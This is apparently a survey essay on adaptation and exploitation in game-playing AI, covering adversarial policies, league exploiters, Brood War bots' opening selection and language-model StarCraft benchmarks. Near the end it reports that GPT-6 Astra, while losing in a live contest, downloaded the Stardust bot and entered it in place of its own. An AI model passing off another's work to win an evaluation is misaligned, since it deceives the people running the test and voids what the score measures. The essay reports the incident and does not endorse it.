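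Human opponents also found weaknesses, though more slowly. Using its one team, the best agent won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. It also won games against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. The players said it was very strong at first but played noticeably worse in certain situations, and that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. This matches what happened to ROA-Star in its long series against professionals, although Angliss and colleagues don't give game-by-game results.

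The agents trained on one team also formed a cycle. The fictitious-play agent won 83 of 100 games against the agent that started from human play and then used fictitious play. The agent that started from human play won 83 against the double-oracle agent, which won 62 against the fictitious-play agent.

### Adversaries in fighting games and StarCraft II

*Adversarial Policies* (2020), by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, made training an adversary against a frozen policy well known, and the same method later produced the attack on KataGo. The researchers used simulated humanoid robots that had learned through self-play. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker with less than 3% as much experience as the runner had needed. The new blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in odd positions,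 and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

When the researchers hid the adversarial blocker's position from the runner, the runner went from losing heavily to winning almost every time. The adversary had been winning because seeing its strange posture led the runner's network to choose bad movements. However, a runner that can't see its opponent does worse against normal blockers. Hiding the opponent helped very little in StarCraft, where the blind agents at best matched the agents that could see.

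Guo, Wu and colleagues extended this kind of attack to StarCraft II in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021). The earlier method rewards the adversary only for its own success, which is enough in a zero-sum game. Many training rewards aren't zero-sum, so Guo and colleagues also rewarded the adversary for reducing its target's score. The new adversaries exploited targets more effectively than the earlier method's adversaries did, and targets retrained against the new adversaries became more resistant.

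*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared several training methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II. Ding's Princeton doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a chapter on this comparison. In the game, two players try to knock each other out with punches, kicks and special moves. Timing matters a great deal, because an attack that misses can leave a player briefly open to attack. The agents saw the same picture as a human player, in low resolution, and both sides controlled the same character, Ryu.

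Li, Ding and colleagues began with a policy trained against the game's hardest computer-controlled Ryu. They improved it with different training methods, including fictitious self-play, response oracles and a small version of AlphaStar's league. They then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against each one until the exploiter stopped improving. They trained both the agents and the exploiters with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

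| How the agent trained | Elo (left side / right side) | New exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the computer-controlled Ryu only | not rated | 99% / 99% |
| Against another learner | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Against a learner with a different learning speed | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Response oracles | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
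| League training | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

This would be an even match between perfect players, so the exploiter's 94% win rate shows that the league agent is still highly exploitable. On the left side, the league agent was rated 603 points above the agent trained by fictitious self-play, a gap that corresponds to winning about 97% of games under the Elo formula. Yet this much stronger agent was almost as easy to exploit, as the exploiter's win rate fell only from 100% to 94%.

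The league's own exploiters used the same algorithm and had beaten earlier versions of its main agents. Unlike them, the new exploiter had a target that no longer changed.

These agents were not champions, though. Most were rated below the computer-controlled Ryu, which had a rating of 1,395 on the left and 1,541 on the right, and the league agent on the right was also rated slightly below it. The league had only one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side, and none of them learned from human games. A larger league might have left fewer weaknesses. The results show that adding exploiters to training is not enough by itself, but they don't show how exploitable AlphaStar was.

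People could also beat these agents with very simple play. Li, Ding and colleagues report that the agents sometimes reacted sensibly, for example by blocking when a person attacked. But a player who stayed in a defensive posture and kicked low at the right moments could beat them rather consistently. The researchers don't say how many games they played or how good the players were. Still, a person who repeats one tactic is easy to predict, so an agent able to change its play during a match should have had a good chance of finding a counter.

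### Training frozen weights to adapt

The agents in these experiments were rewarded during training for winning the current game, and they carried nothing over to the next one. Researchers can change both conditions while keeping the weights fixed during testing.

DeepMind did this with an agent called AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA moves around a simulated three-dimensional world and has to reach goals by handling objects. Each task has its own rules, some of them hidden. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touch, and the agent has to discover this by experiment. It gets several attempts at the same task. The world resets after each attempt, but the agent keeps its memory.

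Training rewards the agent for its results over all the attempts, so it can do better by spending part of the first one learning how the task works. AdA practised on a huge variety of computer-generated tasks, and the training system favoured those that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. DeepMind then froze the weights and tested AdA on hand-designed tasks it had not seen in training. Its scores rose over the first few attempts, about as fast as those of people who tried the same tasks.

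AdA is therefore a clear example of a frozen policy that adapts from one attempt to the next. The fixed policy includes how to experiment and how to use the results. A StarCraft agent built the same way could remember its first nine games against a person when it starts the tenth.

AdA's tests differed greatly from such a match. The held-out tasks used the same kind of world, the same physics and similar types of rule as the training tasks, so AdA was combining familiar elements in new ways. It did not master all the held-out tasks. Some tasks had a second player, but the two players cooperated. A task's hidden rules also stay the same while the agent investigates them, whereas a human opponent can change plans as soon as the agent has worked out the old one, or lose a game on purpose to mislead it.

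Recent work has concentrated on adapting to opponents within one game. In *SLICR*, Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026) trained agents to infer an opponent's strategy from the agents' own observations and actions. The method resembles ROA-Star's opponent modelling, but SLICR's network learns by reconstructing what the opponents saw and did and predicting what they will do next.

The researchers compared this agent with a version that makes no such inference and looks for one strategy to use against every opponent. They tested both against opponents that neither had faced in training, in an extended version of SMAC-Hard and in two football exercises where a single attacker tries to score.

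| Test against held-out opponents | With inference | Without inference |
|---|---|---|
| Three Marines (infantry) on each side | 89% won | 87% won |
| Two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side | 98% won | 92% won |
| Three Stalkers against three Zealots | 86% won | 87% won |
| Football, with defenders chasing from behind | 37 goals in 100 attempts | 14 goals |
| Football, with two defenders in front | 44 goals in 100 attempts | 12 goals |

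In the StarCraft battles, inferring the opponent's strategy made little difference. An agent can evidently win most of these small fights with one sound way of playing, so its high win rate against unfamiliar opponents is not good evidence of adaptation. The football exercises are more promising, because the agent with inference scored more than twice as often as the agent without it. But it also had nearly twice as many weights, which may explain part of the gain. Rafieioskouei and colleagues created most of the held-out opponents with the same few algorithms they used for the training opponents, so the two groups may have played in similar ways.

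Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that inference sometimes adds little because an agent may recognise that the enemy is fighting in a new way without having learned a useful response. They gave MAPPO a network that infers the current version of the battle from what has happened so far. Its average win rate on held-out versions rose from 34.5% to 40.1%, but with 30 training versions it rose only from 17.2% to 18.2%. They also removed the extra reward from LEICA while keeping its inference. With ten training versions, its win rate on held-out versions fell from 56.5% to 28.1%.

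The enemies in those battles responded to the soldiers' movements but never learned from a defeat. Kim and colleagues ran a small experiment with opponents that learn, using a game of tag in which chasers and runners trained against each other. When agents trained with LEICA played agents trained with MAPPO, the LEICA agents did better in both roles. The researchers call this result preliminary, and the agents were no longer learning during the comparison.

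## Brood War bots and language models that revise their plans

Bots for the original StarCraft have been changing their play between games for more than a decade. Most contain no neural network and instead follow rules that a programmer wrote for each opening and battle. They keep a file on every opponent, so after a loss they can open differently in the next game. AlphaStar and ROA-Star played at a much higher level but could not adjust between games in this way.

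Tournament organisers designed their contests to let bots use these files. According to the report on the 2015 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition, an annual Brood War tournament for bots, every bot played every other bot once per round. Bots saved notes to a folder during their games, and after each round the organisers copied the notes to a second folder that the bot could read. The 22 entrants played about 90 rounds, so by the end a bot could draw on notes from almost 90 earlier games against the same opponent.

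### Choosing the next opening from past results

A bot with several openings faces a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The bot can learn how often an opening beats a given opponent only by playing it. If it always repeats the opening with the best record, it may miss a better one, but if it keeps experimenting, it spends games on openings that lose.

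Jay Scott's bot Steamhammer uses a fairly simple rule, which he describes in *Steamhammer 1.4.2 opening selection by the opponent model*:

- In the first five games against an opponent, Steamhammer picks openings that suit the two races or the plan it expects from that opponent.
- If an opening has won every game so far, Steamhammer plays it again, even during the first five games.
- After that, it experiments in 5% of games if it has always won and in 15% if it has always lost.
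- In all other games it plays the opening with the best win rate, using a blend of its results on the current map and on all maps.

Suppose a bot with this rule has three openings (a rush, a greedy opening and a cautious one) and plays every game on the same map. It rushes in game 1 and loses, then plays greedily in game 2 and loses again. In game 3 it plays cautiously and wins. The cautious opening now has a perfect record, so the bot repeats it, winning game 4 and losing game 5.

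Before game 6, the cautious opening has won two of its three games, and each of the others has lost its only game. The bot has won 40% of its games overall. If the rate of experiments changes evenly between its two limits, the bot will experiment 11% of the time and use the cautious opening the rest of the time.

Now suppose the opponent finds a counter-strategy that beats the cautious opening every time. After ten more losses, that opening's record is two wins in 13 games, or 15%, and the bot still prefers it to the rush, which has 0%. The bot will change openings only if it experiments, which it does in at most about one game in seven. If it tries the rush and wins, the rush's record rises to one win in two, and the bot switches to it. Scott suspected that his numbers were wrong here and that the rate of experiments should rise towards 100% as the losses continue.

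Other rules give up on a failing favourite sooner. *Ecgberht*, a bot that plays Terran, uses a method called UCB-1. In its standard form, UCB-1 gives each opening the score

w/n + √(2 ln N / n),

where w is the number of games the opening has won, n is the number it has played and N is the total number of games against this opponent. The second term is a bonus for openings that the bot has rarely tried, much like the bonus for neglected moves in KataGo's search.

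| Opening | Record after five games | Win rate | UCB-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0 wins, 1 loss | 0% | 1.79 |
| Greedy | 0 wins, 1 loss | 0% | 1.79 |
| Cautious | 2 wins, 1 loss | 67% | 1.70 |

With this rule, the bot would try the rush or the greedy opening again in game 6, because one loss is weak evidence of how good an opening is. But it would have to give up a promising opening for that game, and it would probably lose again if the first two losses weren't due to chance.

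Steamhammer's record against Locutus, the top-ranked bot at a 2018 tournament, looks much like the example. *CIG 2018 what Steamhammer learned* reports that Steamhammer tried six openings in 15 games. It lost all six games it played with five of the openings, but won five of nine with the sixth. Steamhammer had therefore found an opening that roughly held its own against Locutus, but it lost six games trying the others.

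### Opponents that learn too

Records of this kind can raise a bot's win rate considerably. In the 2015 AIIDE tournament, a bot called Aiur had won 63% of its games by round 20 and 73% by the end of the tournament at round 90, so it must have won about 76% of its games after round 20. In the second half of the tournament, a learning bot called Overkill took third place from UAlbertaBot, which did no learning that year.

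UAlbertaBot was the only entrant that won more than half of its games against every other bot, yet it finished fourth. The three bots above it each had at least one opponent they couldn't beat consistently, but they won more against the rest. Learning had raised average results without removing the worst matchups.

Aiur also took tens of games against each opponent to improve, whereas the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition report says that human players needed only a game or two to find a bot's small mistakes and then won most of the time. A person can see why they lost after one defeat, but a bot that stores only wins and losses has to play enough games for a pattern to appear in its results.

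The numbers can also be out of date. Steamhammer's author noticed that the bot was using old results to choose openings against another bot, Iron. Those results came from an earlier version that couldn't recognise Iron's plan. The new version could, but the old losses still counted against openings that might now have worked.

A more serious difficulty is that the opponent may also be learning. *Changes*, ZZZKBot's change log, explains that the bot's method of choosing strategies assumes opponents do not learn from earlier games. Its programmer expected the bot to learn faster in the long run against opponents that do not learn, and perhaps to do worse against those that do. If a bot always repeats an opening with a perfect record, an opponent that keeps its own records can predict that opening after the bot's first win and prepare for it. Steamhammer's author later changed his bot's learning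 partly to mislead such opponents, as he reports in *AIIDE 2018 what Steamhammer learned*.

Some of these opponents won more crudely, by making Steamhammer crash, which counts as a loss. At the 2018 tournament where it met Locutus, Steamhammer crashed more often than its author expected, and he worked out that many opponents had learned to cause the crashes. They could do this without detecting the bug, by repeating a plan that kept winning.

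*Pluto* is a Brood War bot in which a single neural network, trained by self-play, controls the whole game for all three races. Before each game, the bot picks an opening using its record of wins and losses against that opponent. SMARTmania's *Umělé inteligenci není podvádění cizí, ve hře StarCraft chtěla vyhrát nekalým způsobem* quotes a benchmark organiser who called Pluto the best StarCraft bot in the world in October 2026. Pluto's documentation gives no figures for how much this record contributes.

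### Learning when to switch during a game

In *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*, Gehring, Ju and colleagues (2018) at Facebook trained a network to switch a Zerg bot's plans during a game instead of between games. The bot had 25 hand-written build orders. Each one specified which units to make, when to build new bases and when to attack, and could take over at any point in a game.

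Every five seconds, the network estimates Q(o, a), the chance of winning if the bot switches to build order a after making the observations o. The bot switches only if another build order's estimate is at least 0.01 higher than the current one's, which stops it from going back and forth over tiny differences. For example, if the current build order has an estimated chance of 0.52, the bot would switch to one with 0.58 but not to one with 0.525.

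To learn these values, the network needed examples of switches, including bad ones. The researchers ran 2.8 million games in which the bot changed its build order at random moments, and trained the network to predict who won. They then continued training in games where the network mostly made the choices itself. Some versions also learned to predict how many units of each type the opponent had, including hidden ones. ROA-Star later used a form of this opponent modelling. Some versions received a list of enemy units seen earlier in the game, while others received only the units in view.

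The researchers tested each version against the bots it had trained with and against two held-out bots.

| Version | Training bots | Held-out version of Locutus | Held-out version of McRave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching | 79% | 39% | 56% |
| Switching, visible units only | 88% | 64% | 71% |
| The same, with prediction of hidden units | 88% | 58% | 72% |
| Switching, with list of units seen earlier | 89% | 59% | 69% |
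| The same, with prediction of hidden units | 89% | 60% | 73% |

Switching helped against every group of opponents, and it helped more against the held-out bots than the familiar ones. Predicting hidden units made no clear difference to the win rate, even though the predictions looked sensible. The differences among the four switching versions against the held-out bots are small enough to be due to chance.

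However, the network had probably practised against bots similar to the held-out ones, Locutus and McRave, because the list of opponents also includes other versions of both. The test also started games with every available build order, good or bad, so some of the gain must have come from abandoning poor openings that a bot with good records would not have chosen. Gehring and colleagues did not let any player adapt between test games, so they didn't measure the combined effect of the two methods.

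The network also started choosing only after six minutes, unless the bot detected a rush or buildings hidden near its base. Before then, the bot had seen too little of the opponent. An attack the bot didn't recognise could be over by the time the network took control.

Another 2018 bot shows how much results can depend on the choice of opponents. LastOrder, described in *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018), used reinforcement learning to decide what to build and when to attack. It won 83% of its games against the bots from the 2017 AIIDE competition, which it had also trained against, and did better than 26 of the 28 entrants. That result was a poor guide to the 2018 competition, where the same version came 11th of 25. Other programmers had had a year to improve their bots, so the fall in rank doesn't measure generalisation alone.

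### Combining small choices into many plans

A menu can also offer parts of a plan instead of whole build orders. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) splits a plan into four parts: how to run the economy, which units to make, how to use the army, and whether workers should harass the enemy. Each part has a few options, which gives 192 combinations. The game is MicroRTS, a small strategy game on a grid that researchers use because it is much simpler than StarCraft.

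One part of the system, the strategist, chooses a combination, and a neural network called the executor carries it out. The strategist stores estimated win rates for every combination against each type of opponent it met in training. During a game it compares what it has seen of the opponent with those types and gives each one a probability. The score of a combination g is then

q(g) = Σ b(r) p(r, g),

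where b(r) is the probability that the opponent is of type r, and p(r, g) is the estimated chance that g wins against that type at this stage of the game.

Suppose one combination wins 80% of games against rushers and 20% against greedy players, while another wins 40% against rushers and 90% against greedy players. If the strategist estimates a 70% chance that the opponent is a rusher, the first combination scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 and the second scores 0.55. If a scout then finds an extra base and the chance of a rusher falls to 50%, the scores become 0.50 and 0.65, so the strategist switches to the second.

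The researchers compared this system with an ordinary agent with the same basic network and amount of training. Against the two strongest held-out opponents, the ordinary agent won 55% and 1% of its games, while the new system won 97% and 34%. This is good evidence that choosing among plans during a game can help against unfamiliar opponents. But the whole system was frozen during the test and kept no records between games.

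Leenders and colleagues also checked whether the commands changed what the executor did. When the strategist asked for Heavy units, all the new soldiers were Heavy, compared with none in otherwise identical games without the command. Commands to attack or to harass the enemy's workers made no measurable difference. In training, the executor had met the researchers' criteria for carrying out both of these commands about 79% of the time. It apparently did so by playing much as it would have anyway, so the 192 combinations include fewer than 192 distinct plans.

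### What a fixed menu cannot do

With any of these methods, a bot can switch only to a plan it already has. A rock-paper-scissors program that can play only rock and paper can learn to draw with someone who always plays paper, but it can never beat them. Similarly, when a counter-strategy beats every opening a StarCraft bot has, good records will lead the bot to the least bad one. Leenders and colleagues' strategist has a similar problem with an unfamiliar opponent, which it can describe only as a mixture of types it already has.

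Many weaknesses are also in code that all of a bot's openings share. After the 2015 AIIDE tournament, the organisers had the best bots play Djem5, one of the strongest Protoss players outside Korea. UAlbertaBot repeatedly attacked or retreated based on a simulation of who would win each fight. Djem5 placed a wall of Zealots in front of his Dragoons, which shoot from a distance. UAlbertaBot's soldiers tried to reach the Dragoons, could not get past the wall, and died near it. In the next game the bot played a different race with a different opening and lost again. Its simulation did not account for an upgrade that let the Dragoons shoot further, so its soldiers repeatedly walked into range.

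The tournament winner, tscmoo, lost three games to Djem5. In the first, it built defences at its second base, and Djem5's Zealots ran past them to kill the workers in the main base. The organiser then forgot to copy the bot's notes, so tscmoo used the same approach in the second game and lost for much the same reason. The organiser said the bot would have switched to another opening if it had had its notes. It played differently in the third game and lasted longer, but then its battle simulation predicted defeat, so its army fled in several directions and Djem5 won again.

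When a bot's simulation is faulty, a programmer has to find the fault and rewrite the code, usually between tournaments, because changing the bot's opening does not fix it. The top three bots of 2014 finished seventh, sixth and tenth in 2015, which suggests how much the field could change in a year of such work.

### Language models that write bots

Language models can now do some of this rewriting themselves. In Kai McPheeters's StarSkirmish benchmark, a model writes a Brood War bot, watches how the bot loses, and changes the code. The October version, described in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), gives each model one hour.

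The model starts with a Protoss bot that only collects minerals. It also receives the source code of three simple demonstration bots, a combat simulator and a program that analyses maps. It writes its own bot in C++ and can play practice games at any time against opponents of different strengths. After each game it can read a summary, a transcript and its bot's log. If the log shows that a rush killed the bot's workers, the model can write a defence, compile the new version and play the same opponent again. It has no internet access. The final bot is the version in the folder when the hour ends.

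Nine models had five runs each. Every final bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents: ten competitive bots written by people and the three demonstration bots. GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI scored highest, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came next, each winning between 37% and 39% of games. Astra must therefore have won more than 39%. Even if it won every game against the demonstration bots, it must have won at least a fifth of its games against the competitive ones, which is impressive for an hour's work.

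But Astra won only 7% of its 270 games (about 19) against the three strongest bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, and no other model did better. People had spent far longer than an hour working on those bots. McPheeters also notes that real tournaments are considerably harder than these games, which were all Protoss against Protoss on three two-player maps.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra, Sol and Argon began playing them early in the hour, while their bots were still losing. The weakest models rarely or never played them. Losing to strong opponents may reveal more faults than beating weak ones. Better models may also write a working bot sooner and so have more time for difficult opponents. Fable 5.1 scored 37% after practising almost entirely against weaker bots, so practice against the strongest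 ones wasn't essential for a good result.

StarSkirmish tests how well a model can learn from losses to known opponents. All 13 bots in the final test were also available for practice, so a model could have written a specific answer to each, and a high score wouldn't show how its bot would cope with an unfamiliar plan. The earlier version, which McPheeters (2026) describes in *StarSkirmish Bench*, came a little closer to testing that, because the models' bots also played one another. In LLM Skirmish (2026), a similar benchmark with a different strategy game, models play each other over five rounds and can rewrite their code after each one, so the opponent may have changed by the time a model's new code is ready.

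StarSkirmish v0.2 did not include later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, and McPheeters doesn't seem to have published a newer version. He said in September that current models benefit from more than an hour and that he planned versions with much more time.

A live contest that began on 2 October hints at what more time might do. Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft* reports that when Astra kept losing to strong bots, it downloaded Stardust and entered it in place of its own bot. McPheeters restored Astra's own code and let it continue. Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas para intentar vencer* (2026) reports that Astra's bot then beat the high-level bots and had only Pluto left to play. Infobae gives no scores, so the result can't be compared directly with the 7%.

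The model can revise its plan after a loss, but the bot it writes is ordinary code. If an opponent does something in the final test that the model never saw in practice, the bot can respond only if the model happened to write a rule that covers it. The model is no longer used at that stage to read the log and work out what went wrong, so the finished bot, like a frozen policy, is not revised after a loss.

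### Language models that play directly

A language model that plays the game itself can in principle reason about a surprise as soon as it sees one, but StarCraft doesn't stop while the model is thinking. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* reports on 171 matches between language models that gave the orders themselves, and concludes that none played beyond a beginner's level.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running Astra at a very high reasoning setting, won all 18 of its games. It took fewer than 13 actions a minute, or about one every five seconds, while AlphaStar on Battle.net could take up to 22 every five seconds. At the other extreme, Grok 4.6 issued six batches of commands in a 43-minute game, about one every seven minutes, and never built a soldier.

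At this speed, even a nearly harmless surprise could set a model back. Codex often sent a single Probe, the Protoss worker, across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. One Probe does little damage, and a person would chase it away with a worker or two and carry on. The opposing models often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond, and built nothing in the meantime. The Probe worked as a counter-strategy because its opponents were slow to decide, whatever their build order.

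Swerdlow suggests that the time spent thinking may explain why some models did better when set to think less, but the results are inconclusive. GPT-5.6 Sol won 12, 13 and 11 of its 18 games at low, medium and very high effort, and differences that small could easily be chance. Astra did better with more thinking, winning 14, 16 and 18. Newer models also took more account of the time thinking takes, while older ones tended to play as if the game were turn-based.

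Codex had trouble with coordination as well as slow thinking. It often created separate helpers to run the economy, produce soldiers and command the army. They communicated so little that the army helper sent each new soldier to attack alone while the others were planning a larger force. When Swerdlow gave Codex some direction, it timed its attacks much better.

He believes a beginner using a cannon rush, which beat AlphaStar several times on Battle.net, would have won every one of these games. Nobody tested this, but it is plausible because the defender has to notice the first building and respond within seconds. Astra could write a bot that beat some competitive programs, but it had trouble with simple attacks when it played directly. Its own reasoning could not react many times a second, as the code it wrote beforehand could.

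Two systems for StarCraft II reduce how much a language model has to reason during a game. One of them, EpicStar, is presented in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026). It stores moments from earlier wins, finds the closest match among those at the same point in the game with similar units, and reuses the action that followed. It also occasionally prompts the language model for new actions and fits them into gaps in the old sequence.

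Wu and Hu ran EpicStar with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, which are far behind current ones. Against the game's built-in opponent at level 5, EpicStar won between 58% and 75% of games, compared with 55% to 60% for an earlier method that lacked its memory. At level 6, EpicStar won at most 30%. The built-in opponent used five styles of play, including rushes and air attacks. At level 6, the version with GPT-4o mini won one game in eight against rushes.

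In these tests, EpicStar's memory came from five games that a scripted program had won, so EpicStar could not learn from a losing plan before the next game. It also faced the same kind of built-in opponent as in the stored games, so the experiment didn't test new counter-strategies.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present StarWM in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*. A language model proposes an action, a second model predicts what the player will see five seconds later, and the language model then keeps or changes its proposal. In one example, the language model proposed a Supply Depot, a building that lets a player support more units. The prediction showed that this would use up most of the player's minerals while there was still plenty of room for more units, so the language model trained a worker instead.

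This raised win rates against the built-in opponent by 30 percentage points at level 5, 15 at level 6 and 30 at level 7. Zhang and colleagues varied that opponent's style at random, but they had trained the prediction model on games against the same opponent at levels 6 and 7. They did not test opponents that searched for a weakness.

The predictions were also much better for the player's own side. The error in predicted unit positions was 3.5 for the player's own units, against 8.4 for a baseline that assumed nothing would change. For enemy units the error was 18.1, slightly worse than the baseline's 16.1. StarWM's advantage therefore probably came mostly from managing its own economy and production better. To answer a surprise attack, it would need to predict the enemy's movements, which it did no better than the baseline.
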